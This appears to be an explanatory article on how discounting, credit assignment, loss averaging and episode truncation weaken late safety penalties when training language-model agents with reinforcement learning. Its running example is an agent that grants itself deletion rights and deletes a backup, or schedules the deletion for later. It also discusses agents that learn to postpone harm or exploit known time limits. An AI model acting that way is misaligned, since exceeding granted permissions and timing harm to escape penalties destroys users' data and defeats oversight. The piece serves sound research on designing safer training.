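# Discounting, credit assignment and the weight of late safety penalties in reinforcement learning for agents

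## Episodes, returns and safety penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what happens, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Nobody supplies the right action for each situation, as they would in ordinary supervised training. The system gets only the score, which may come late and be sparse or noisy (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). Developers now use this method to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many rounds, calling tools such as a file system or a web browser. Some of the things an agent can do are harmful, and a simple way to discourage harm is to subtract points when it happens. How much the agent learns from this penalty depends on the training setup and can change when the harm comes late in a long run.

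Suppose an agent works for 50 turns, where a turn is one message or tool call. The model writes 200 tokens (word fragments, produced one at a time) in each turn, or 10,000 in total. At turn 10, the agent gives itself permission to delete files. At turn 40, it deletes a backup that it was not asked to touch. At turn 50, it finishes the task. The reward is +1 for success and −1 for the deletion. This is a small job by current standards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. It cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

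### States, actions and returns

At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a number. For a language-model agent, the state is roughly the task plus the history of messages, tool calls and results. One complete run is called an episode, also known as a trajectory or rollout. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

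The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the last step $T$, with later rewards possibly scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training is meant to maximize the objective $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G_1]$, the average return from the first step. If $\gamma = 1$, rewards are not discounted. The return in the example is then 0 from every turn through turn 40, because the success and the deletion cancel, and 1 from turn 41 onward.

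Two averages turn returns into something an agent can learn from. The value $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ there and follows its policy afterward. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

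The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. In practice nobody knows $V$ exactly, so many methods train a critic, a second model that predicts it.

Suppose the agent always finishes the task, deletes the backup in one of every ten episodes in which it holds deletion rights, and cannot delete it without them. If it holds the rights just before turn 40, its expected return at that point is 0.9. Deleting the backup leads to a return of 0 and so has an advantage of −0.9, while leaving it alone leads to a return of 1 and has an advantage of +0.1.

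### From advantages to updates

Policy-gradient methods change the parameters in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over all $N$ steps in a batch of sampled episodes and the hats mark estimates. An action with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A penalty inside the reward therefore has only one way into the policy: it has to move some $\hat A_t$.

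Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, uses each batch for several rounds of updates and limits how much the policy gains by drifting away from the one that collected the data. Write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over all steps in the batch. PPO maximizes

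$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 10 percent and its advantage is negative, the incentive to push it down runs out at 8 percent, and any further drop has to wait for the next batch. The clip matters: on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with no clip or other brake −0.39. PPO usually takes its advantages from a critic through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions.

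For a language model the critic is typically another model about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) adds that a critic accurate at every token may be hard to train when only the last token receives a score. That paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several outputs for the same prompt (64 per question in its own training on mathematics). If output $i$ has total reward $R_i$, every token in it receives the same advantage:

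$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Zhang gives the formula without dividing by the standard deviation. The same rule applies to agents. In the multi-turn setup that *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from, every token the model writes, in any turn of the episode, gets the same advantage.

If the example is grouped with two episodes that succeed without harm and one that fails without harm, the four totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. All 10,000 tokens of the episode with the deletion get an advantage of −1, including the 2,000 that came after the deletion and finished the job properly. The tokens of the harmless failure also get −1. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with rewards at several points in the output, in which a token's advantage is the sum of only the normalized rewards that come after it. The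 deletion's score would then no longer be added to the advantages of the tokens in turns 41 to 50.

### Tokens or turns

Agent training uses two definitions of a step, a token or a whole turn, and *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents both. In the turn view, the complete response at turn $k$ is one action. In the token view, the same response is a sequence of actions $y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,L_k}$, one for each of its $L_k$ tokens. Tool output that arrives between responses becomes part of the next state, but it is not an action in either view because the policy did not choose it. The reward for turn $k$ is assigned to the whole turn in the turn view. In the token view, it is assigned to the last token of the response, and the earlier tokens receive zero reward.

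The example episode has 50 steps if each turn counts as a step, or 10,000 if each token does. The −1 for the deletion falls at turn 40, or token 8,000. The action that made the deletion possible came in turn 10, which ends at token 2,000, so the harm follows it by 30 steps in turns or 6,000 in tokens. A discount factor below 1 shrinks a reward with every step, so the same factor would shrink this penalty far more over 6,000 steps than over 30. A discount factor quoted without its unit therefore means little. Chen and colleagues use a factor of 1 for tokens and 0.95 for turns.

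The views also differ in how the state changes between steps. Within a response, as Zhang describes it, the next state is the text so far plus one more token. Between turns, the environment reacts, partly at random and partly in ways the agent can't see. For example, the transcript at turn 40 may not show that the deleted file was the only backup, in which case a critic that takes only the transcript as input has little basis for estimating value.

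### A penalty in the reward, or a cost beside it

The simplest way to teach an agent that a harm such as a deletion is bad is to subtract a penalty from its reward. If $c_t$ is 1 when a harm occurs and 0 otherwise, the agent trains on $r_t - w c_t$, where the developer chooses the weight $w$. Bista gives an example from drones that serve as flying base stations, where the reward is the quality of service minus weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and constraint violations. If the safety penalties are too weak, the learned policy may still violate the constraints.

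Subtracting a penalty from the reward determines how much a violation must improve the chance of success to be worthwhile. At a weight of 0.3, deleting the backup would increase the expected total whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. Subtraction also loses information. With the weight of 1 in the example, a success with a deletion and a failure without one both total 0, so a method that uses only totals cannot distinguish them.

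The alternative is to leave the reward alone and record the harm as a second signal, a safety cost.

| Turn | Last token | Event | Reward with penalty subtracted | Reward with cost kept apart | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | Agent gives itself deletion rights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 8,000 | Agent deletes the backup | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 10,000 | Agent finishes the task | +1 | +1 | 0 |

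The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximizes expected return subject to a limit on expected cost, $J_C(\pi) \le d$. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a return, value function and advantage for the cost in the same way as for the reward. With undiscounted costs, a limit of $d = 0.02$ would allow two deletions per hundred episodes on average, however much a third might increase success.

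Even with a limit on expected cost, the algorithm still has to weight reward and cost to combine them into one update. One option is to penalize the policy for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) points out that with a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, the solution typically matches that of the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients can make the updates noisier and the policy too cautious. Another option is a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, a weight that training raises while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers once it complies. Recording cost separately from reward keeps harm visible however much reward the agent earned, and lets cost have its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$.

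### What "late" can mean

The claim that training neglects a late harm can be about the objective, the harmful action, or whatever led up to it. Even in this small example, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

The objective determines which policy would be best if training worked perfectly, and so how much the deletion counts. It adds up rewards as seen from turn 1, so a discount factor below 1 reduces the weight of a harm at turn 40 but leaves a harm at turn 2 with almost its full weight. Without discounting, a policy that deletes the backup in one of ten episodes loses 0.1 on average, whichever turn the deletion happens on.

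Discounting doesn't weaken the penalty's effect on the deletion itself, because both occur at turn 40 and the return for that turn excludes the 39 turns before it. The strength of that effect depends on other things, including the scale of the advantages in the batch and how the loss averages over tokens. *DeepSeekMath* divides each output's loss by its length, so a 200-token deletion turn carries 2 percent of the loss in a 10,000-token episode and 20 percent in a 1,000-token one. Yin and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole group, which removes the disadvantage of long episodes relative to short ones, but short commands still carry less weight. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) observes that under an average over all tokens, an action's total contribution grows with its token count. For the same advantage, a deletion that takes 20 tokens to write therefore has a tenth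 of the effect of one that takes 200.

Suppose the agent takes the deletion rights at turn 10 in half of its episodes. The expected return is 0.95 before that turn and 0.9 after the agent takes the rights, so the advantage of taking them is −0.05, one-eighteenth of the figure for the deletion. These figures assume no discounting and perfect knowledge of the averages. Part of the gap is correct, since taking the rights does no damage nine times out of ten. But such a small signal is hard to detect in samples. An agent that judges turn 10 by what actually followed will see +0.05 in nine such episodes and −0.95 in the tenth. If training stops the deletions at turn 40, the advantage of taking the rights goes to zero, and nothing in the reward then discourages the agent from holding rights it was never meant to have.

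The parts of a training setup affect these questions separately. The discount factor changes how much the deletion counts in the objective and how much blame turn 10 receives, but not the penalty charged at turn 40. The parameter $\lambda$ in GAE determines how far back an observed penalty affects the advantage estimates, without changing the objective. Reward normalization rescales the learning signal against the deletion along with every other signal in the batch. A separate cost with its own limit changes the problem that the agent is solving. Fixing one part may not fix the others. For example, an undiscounted cost gives the deletion its full weight in the objective, but the agent may still take the rights at turn 10 if its critic never connects them with the deletion 30 turns later.

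## What a discount factor does to a late penalty

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, so a penalty at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ when seen from step 1. (Many papers number the first step 0, which makes the weight $\gamma^t$.) In the running example, the agent deletes the backup at turn 40, so the penalty keeps $0.99^{39} \approx 0.68$ of its weight at a factor of 0.99 per turn and $0.95^{39} \approx 0.14$ at 0.95. If the discount applies per token, even a factor closer to 1 shrinks the penalty far more. At 0.999 per token, the weight is about 0.0004 at the first token of the deletion turn and 0.0003 at the last token, where the penalty is applied.

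A common summary of a discount factor is its effective horizon. If a reward of 1 arrived at every step forever, the discounted total would be

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 20 steps at 0.95. The horizon isn't a cutoff. For factors near 1, a reward that far away still has about 37 percent of its weight, and one three times as far away about 5 percent.

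| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of the turn-40 penalty, seen from the start | Seen from the end of turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per turn | 100 turns | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 per turn | 20 turns | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 per token | 1,000 tokens, or 5 turns | 0.0003 | 0.0025 |

If a turn has 200 tokens, a discount factor of 0.999 per token amounts to $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$ per turn. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn would require about 0.99974 per token.

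Discounting shrinks late benefits along with late harms, so the weight of a late penalty doesn't by itself show whether discounting favors a harmful plan. At 0.95 per turn, the success at turn 50 has a weight of 0.08 from the start, and the deletion has a weight of 0.14. The deletion therefore counts for more relative to the success than it would without discounting. Discounting favors a harmful plan when the benefit comes before the harm.

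### The factor that implementations drop

These weights describe the objective, but the penalty acts on the model through the gradient. For the discounted objective $J_\gamma$, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The discount enters twice. Inside $Q_\gamma$, it depends on the number of steps from an action to its consequences, while the outer factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ depends on the number of steps from the start of the episode to the action. The outer factor is needed because a better choice at step $t$ raises the return from step $t$, which the objective multiplies by $\gamma^{t-1}$.

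Common implementations keep the inner discount but drop the outer one, which greatly changes how much the deletion counts. At a discount of 0.95 per turn, leaving the backup alone at turn 40 gives a discounted return of 0.60, since the success is ten turns away, and deleting it gives −0.40. An agent that deletes the backup in one of ten such episodes averages 0.50, so the deletion has an advantage of −0.90, the same as without discounting. The exact gradient would multiply this advantage by 0.14, giving −0.12, but the usual implementation applies the full −0.90. An action that is penalized immediately therefore gets the full penalty however late in the episode it occurs.

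Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that a family of methods that rescale the policy gradient omit the outer factor, and showed the effect on a small problem. The state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the best action always equals the state, but the policy can adjust only its average action, which is the same in every state. Without discounting, the best value for that average is 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.995 or 0.5, the discounted objective favors a lower value, because the early states, where the best actions are low, count most. Algorithms with the outer factor found that lower value. All but one of the algorithms without it stayed near 0.5 at both settings, because their updates gave late states as much weight as early ones. Thomas suspected that the exception had a further bias.

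The omission is widespread. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library, leave out the explicit outer factor, including PPO. Only one of the eight accompanying papers points this out.

They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective. Their proof uses a task with two decisions. The right choice at the first state leads to a second state, where the right choice earns +1. Let $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$ be the probabilities of the two right choices, each with its own parameter, and let $\sigma'$ be the slope of $\sigma$. The updates to the two parameters are

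$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

If these were the slopes of one smooth function, the rate at which $F_1$ changes with $\theta_2$ would equal the rate at which $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$. The rates are $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which match only when $\gamma = 1$. They differ otherwise because the decision that set up the reward gets credit discounted by one step, while the decision that collected it gets full credit. Taking the deletion rights and deleting the backup are related in the same way, but are 30 turns apart.

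Dropping the factor can also do harm. In another of their examples, the policy has one parameter, so the agent has the same chance of taking the good action in every state. The good action earns +1 at the first state, then −2 at the second, followed by +100. The bad action earns −1, then +2, followed by −100. With $\gamma = 0$, the update at the second state compares only −2 with +2. The exact gradient would give this comparison no weight, but without the outer factor, the comparison outweighs the one at the first state. Training therefore pushes the agent toward always taking the bad action, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas add that similar cases exist at $\gamma = 0.99$ if the task is long enough. Dropping the factor thus gives a late action its full immediate penalty, but it also gives full weight to late choices that look good only because their consequences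 are far off.

These proofs concern exact average updates. A revision of October 2026 makes clear that they don't rule out PPO following a proper gradient of its own loss on a fixed batch of data. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a more favorable reading, in which the update without the outer factor is the gradient of the undiscounted objective plus an error of at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. If training raises $\gamma$ toward 1 so that $1-\gamma$ shrinks at least in proportion to the falling learning rate, the method keeps the usual convergence guarantees for the undiscounted objective. At a fixed $\gamma$, the error bound is less reassuring, because the constant in the proof grows with the length of the episode.

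The best experimental evidence comes from simulated robots. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, a version that restores the outer factor, on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even though they scored both by discounted return, which DisPPO should maximize. They then flipped the sign of every reward after the step at which $\gamma^t$ first fell below 0.05 (step 59 at a factor of 0.95). Those late rewards hardly affect the score, so the best policy can nearly ignore them. But PPO now lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases, because its updates on the late steps interfered with its behavior on the early ones. Late events therefore shaped the policy even where their weight in the objective was under 5 percent. A language model is a very different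 policy, but its updates use the same arithmetic.

### What discounting still weakens

Discounting, one of the three ways training might neglect a late harm, plainly affects the objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a policy that deletes the backup at turn 40 in one of ten episodes loses 0.014 in expected return from the first turn, instead of the 0.1 it would lose without discounting. Anyone who compares policies by this discounted return will therefore see little difference between a safe agent and a harmful one. The usual update doesn't follow this objective exactly, so it corrects the deletion itself more strongly than it would if the penalty's weight were 0.14.

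Discounting does weaken the blame for earlier enabling actions, because the inner discount applies in every implementation. Without discounting, taking the deletion rights at turn 10 had an advantage of −0.05. Over 30 turns of delay, this shrinks to −0.037 at 0.99 per turn, −0.011 at 0.95 per turn, and about −0.0001 at 0.999 per token. The reward for success doesn't affect these figures, because the agent finishes the task either way. The signal was already hard to detect among random variation between episodes, and at the shorter horizons it nearly disappears.

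The third case is harm that appears long after the action that causes it. Suppose that at turn 10 the agent schedules a cleanup job that will delete the backup at turn 40. No later action is to blame, so the whole penalty must be credited to turn 10. Discounted at 0.95 per turn, it counts there as −0.21, whereas an immediate deletion would have counted as −1. Both deletions are equally destructive, but an agent trained this way has about a fifth of the incentive to avoid the delayed one.

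Discounting also makes postponing a harm look like reducing it. At 0.95 per turn, compare the weight of a deletion put off from turn 40 to turn 50 with that of a deletion at turn 40 that happens in 40 percent fewer episodes:

$$\text{ten turns later: } 0.95^{49} \approx 0.081$$

$$\text{40 percent fewer: } 0.60 \times 0.95^{39} \approx 0.081$$

The objective gives the two changes the same credit, although the first saves no backups. This is true with or without the outer factor, since the ten-turn delay also cuts the weight of the harm by 40 percent when measured from turn 10. The weight halves with about every 14 turns of delay at 0.95 per turn, every 69 turns at 0.99, and every 693 tokens at 0.999 per token. In the last case, the agent could halve the weight of the penalty by writing three and a half turns' worth of extra text before the harm. If this also delays the final reward, the discounted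 value of that reward falls too. The agent can learn to delay the harm only if it has an action that causes a delay, such as using a job scheduler.

### How large a penalty has to be

A developer who keeps the discount can make up for it with a larger penalty. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out how large it must be in systems without randomness. They distinguish a failure from the states that lead to it. Once the cleanup job is running and the agent can't stop it, the backup is still there, but every possible course of action ends with its loss. Call such states doomed, and suppose that failure follows within at most $T_f$ steps of entering one. Then there is a finite threshold $p^*$, and with any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable. Among safe policies it is also still the best one for the original task.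 The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leads to or remains in a doomed state, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent safe. The bracketed term is an upper bound on what the agent could gain by accepting the failure, and the factor in front cancels the discounting.

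If scheduling the job earns the agent an immediate gain $g$, such as a bonus for freeing disk space, and there are no other rewards, the penalty must exceed $g/\gamma^{30}$ to outweigh that gain. That is $1.35g$ with a discount factor of 0.99 per turn and $4.7g$ with 0.95. With 0.999 per token, the delay is 6,000 tokens and the penalty must exceed about $405g$. After taking deletion rights, the agent can still leave the backup alone, so it isn't in a doomed state in this sense. If it would delete the backup in one of ten such episodes, the penalty would have to be ten times larger to deter it from taking the rights at turn 10.

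The order of gain and harm matters as much as the discount. If the gain $g$ came with the final reward at turn 50 instead, a penalty of $0.6g$ would deter the scheduled deletion with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, because the agent would discount the gain by ten turns more than the harm. An agent that earns reward only at the end of its task receives the gain after the harm, but one that also earns rewards for intermediate progress may receive it before.

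Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simplified satellite that must neither crash into its planet nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When the satellite received a reward of 1 for being near its target distance, whatever its speed, it could collect reward on the way to failure, and the penalty had to reach 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, some safe states had lower values than doomed ones, and the penalty had to reach 136. When the only reward was for reaching the target and staying there, any penalty above zero was enough. The required penalty thus depends largely on the task reward. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always reduce it. If safe behavior receives negative reward at each step, a higher $\gamma$ lowers the value of staying safe and can raise the threshold.

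A penalty above the threshold can in theory be as large as one likes, but according to the same paper, very large penalties may lead to poor exploration and make the problem numerically hard to solve. The larger penalty also applies to every other violation. If it is set at 4.7 to deter the scheduled deletion, a direct deletion at turn 40 also incurs 4.7, which may make the agent wary of legitimate file operations. A better remedy, where it is available, follows from the paper's advice to penalize the earlier of two causally linked failures. In the example, the developer would penalize the agent at turn 10 for taking deletion rights or scheduling the job, when there is no delay to discount. This works only for precursors that someone has thought of and can detect.

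The guarantee doesn't carry over to language-model agents. It assumes deterministic dynamics and exact values, while an agent's tools respond partly at random and its critic, if it has one, is a neural network that only approximates values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough under such approximations. The guarantee also doesn't cover a developer who tolerates a small amount of risk. In that case, the right penalty makes safe and unsafe actions equally valuable, so the agent can choose either. Still, the finding that the penalty must grow with delay as $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ is a useful guide to its scale.

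### Reasons to discount anyway

One advantage of discounting is that it puts an upper limit on returns, even in a process that never ends. If no reward exceeds $R$, no discounted return can exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$. Without a discount, values are guaranteed to be finite only if episodes end. Language-model agents have length limits, so this advantage matters little for them.

Variance is a stronger reason to discount. A return summed to the end of a long episode includes the randomness of every later step, and discounting shrinks the contribution of distant steps. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on their robots with critics at five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 and scored the agents by undiscounted return. Although a factor of 1 matched that score, the best factor was always below 1, and 1 usually hurt performance.

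They argue that variance is only part of the explanation. In one test they gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise. This had roughly the expected effect at a factor of 0.99, but at 1 it made performance significantly worse in 4 of 6 tasks. They take this as a sign that predictions over a long horizon generalize less well to states the critic hasn't trained on. This is awkward for safety penalties because the long-range prediction needed to connect turn 10 with turn 40 is the hardest for a critic to learn. A developer who raises $\gamma$ to 1 may therefore get the right target but a worse estimate of it.

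Thomas notes that restoring the outer factor makes the updates shrink quickly toward zero over an episode, so training makes almost no use of late data. Thomas recommends the exact version only where maximizing the discounted objective is critical. It would be a poor choice for an agent whose worst actions come late.

A discount factor can also represent the probability that an episode continues after each step. If an episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted one. Under this interpretation, a discount factor of 0.95 per turn describes an agent that has a 5 percent chance of being switched off after each turn and so reaches turn 40 in only 14 percent of its runs. This justifies giving turn 40 less weight only if runs actually end that often. An agent that regularly works for 50 turns does reach turn 40, and any deletions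 it makes there actually happen, so they shouldn't be discounted for this reason.

### Violations that shorten the horizon

A proposal from February 2026 builds on this reading and makes the chance of continuing depend on how safely the agent acts. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assign each state and action a continuation probability $\alpha(s,a)$, which is lower the worse the violation. Both the reward and the discount are multiplied by it:

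$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad \tilde\gamma(s,a) = \gamma\,\alpha(s,a)$$

A violation therefore reduces the reward at that step and every later step. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 per turn and the deletion has $\alpha = 0.2$. At turn 40, the discounted value of the success is 0.90 if the agent leaves the backup alone and 0.18 if it deletes it. The deletion lowers that value by 0.72 without any explicit penalty.

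The method has two versions. In one, a violation may end the episode. In the other, which the authors call virtual termination, the agent keeps acting but its later rewards count for less. The versions differ in how the usual penalty for straying from a reference policy adds up after a violation. Both can learn from data collected by earlier policies, which is difficult for methods that keep adjusting a multiplier on violations. On a standard set of safety tasks and on simulated humanoids with muscles, the authors report faster learning and better trade-offs between reward and violations than methods based on the constrained Markov decision process.

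The formulas imply a gap in how the design handles late harms, because a violation can reduce the agent's return by no more than the reward that remains. If the agent has already collected its reward and deletes the backup while tidying up afterward, shortening the horizon takes nothing away. The same applies to an agent that is going to fail anyway. The usual discount also still applies, so at turn 10 the agent discounts the reward it would lose from a deletion at turn 40. The paper presents the method as a relaxation that is not equivalent in general to a limit on expected cost.

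### Which factors language-model training uses

Published setups for language models differ from the robotics convention. Neither form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses discounting, and neither does the multi-turn setup that Yin and colleagues start from. Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 1 within a turn and 0.95 between turns.

Tokens and turns need separate discount factors because values used in robotics don't suit tokens. A factor of 0.99, ordinary for a simulated robot, would shrink a penalty to about $6 \times 10^{-27}$ of its weight over 6,000 tokens. With a factor of 1 for tokens, the length of the agent's messages no longer affects how much a penalty shrinks, but the factor of 0.95 between turns still shrinks it. In an episode like the example, a penalty for a deletion at turn 40 would have 21 percent of its weight at turn 10, before any further loss from the parameter $\lambda$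 in GAE. A separate safety cost could have its own factor of 1 while the reward keeps 0.95.

In the undiscounted GRPO setups, by contrast, the penalty applies in full to turn 10 and every other turn in the episode. If an agent trained that way still learns little from a late penalty, the discount factor isn't the reason.

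## Time limits and episodes cut short

An agent can't learn from a penalty, even an undiscounted one, if the episode stops before the harm occurs or if training discards the episode. An episode terminates when something in the task ends it, such as the agent submitting its work or a robot falling over. It is truncated when a limit on turns, tokens or time cuts it off while the task could have continued. No further reward or penalty can follow a termination, but a truncated episode might have produced much more of both if it had continued.

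A critic therefore needs a different training target in each case. If a step earns reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, the simplest target is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) & \text{if it continued, or a limit truncated it} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's own prediction. Using this prediction in place of rewards that nobody observed is known as bootstrapping.

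Suppose training cuts the running example off at turn 30. The correct value at the cutoff is still 0.9 if the agent holds the deletion rights and 1 if it doesn't. If the training code treats the cutoff as the true end of the episode, both values become 0, and so does the advantage of taking the rights at turn 10, which was −0.05 with correct values.

### When the deadline is real

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that have a real deadline from tasks where the limit exists only during training. If the deadline is real, the remaining time is part of the state. When the agent can't observe it, the same situation sometimes leads to more reward and sometimes to none, and the critic learns an average that is wrong in both cases. The paper therefore gives the agent the remaining time as an input. Across 19 simulated control tasks,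 this made PPO perform better and train more stably. The benefit was clearest without discounting, where PPO often diverged if it didn't have the time input.

An agent that knows the deadline can also exploit it. In the paper's smallest example, the agent can wait, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 point at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any losses occur. The best policy for an agent that can't see the time is never to jump. Showing the agent the time left gives it a better policy for the task as defined, but also lets it learn when penalties stop.

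In another example, a car in a queue earns 1 point for reaching an exit. Staying in line moves it forward 50 percent of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time but causes a collision 10 percent of the time. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and stays where it is if an attempt fails without a collision. With two moves left, it does best by staying in line first and overtaking only if that fails. It then reaches the exit 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if it overtakes first. With one move left, overtaking is better, because it succeeds 80 percent of the time and staying in line succeeds 50 percent of the time. The PPO agent that could see the remaining time learned to adapt its risks in this way. A simulated one-legged robot trained with a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led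 to a fall if the simulation had continued.

### When the limit exists only in training

Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the cutoff if the agent will keep working past the training limit once deployed. They changed PPO so that its advantage estimates use the critic's prediction for the last state of a truncated episode. After training on episodes of a few hundred steps, a one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps. In another task, where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted only 50 steps, about long enough to reach one target. The agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO in tests of 1,000 steps.

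This remedy depends on the critic's prediction at the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues say that the predictions must be reliable and suggest starting episodes from varied states so that the critic's training covers enough of the environment. Reliable prediction is also easy for their robot, because its body at step 300 can be in much the same position as at step 50, and the training data includes what follows. A language-model agent's transcript keeps growing. If every training episode stops by turn 30, the critic has no data on what follows a 30-turn transcript and must extrapolate from shorter ones. In the example, it has to detect a difference of 0.1. If it overrates transcripts with deletion rights by that much, the signal against taking those rights disappears. GRPO has no critic, so it can't bootstrap.

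Some agents today are trained with shorter limits than they have in later runs. The coding agents in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) were trained with GRPO on episodes of at most 60 turns and 65,536 tokens, but were evaluated with limits of 150 turns and 131,072 tokens. According to the paper, the shorter budget limits the resources needed to collect several episodes per task. Training therefore couldn't penalize anything these agents might do after turn 60. An agent may carry over restraint it learned on earlier turns, since deleting a file at turn 80 looks much like deleting one at turn 20, but training doesn't test this.

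One remedy is to raise the limit. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a coding agent with a limit of about 65,000 tokens, then doubled both the token limit and the number of turns. The longer stage took more computation and needed new settings to keep training stable. They also suggest starting several episodes from the same partial transcript to isolate the effect of later decisions. With transcripts saved from long runs, training could reach late turns without replaying the early ones. This approach assumes that the developer can restore the files and tools to their earlier state and that the current agent would plausibly have reached the same point.

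### Overlong episodes left out of the loss

Truncation can also remove from training a violation that happened within the limit. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used variant of GRPO, trained a model on mathematics with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Giving truncated answers a bad score could punish sound reasoning for being long, so the developers tried overlong filtering, which sets the loss of every truncated answer to zero. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the filter as a multiplier $m_i$ on all of an output's tokens, equal to 1 if the output ended by itself and 0 otherwise.

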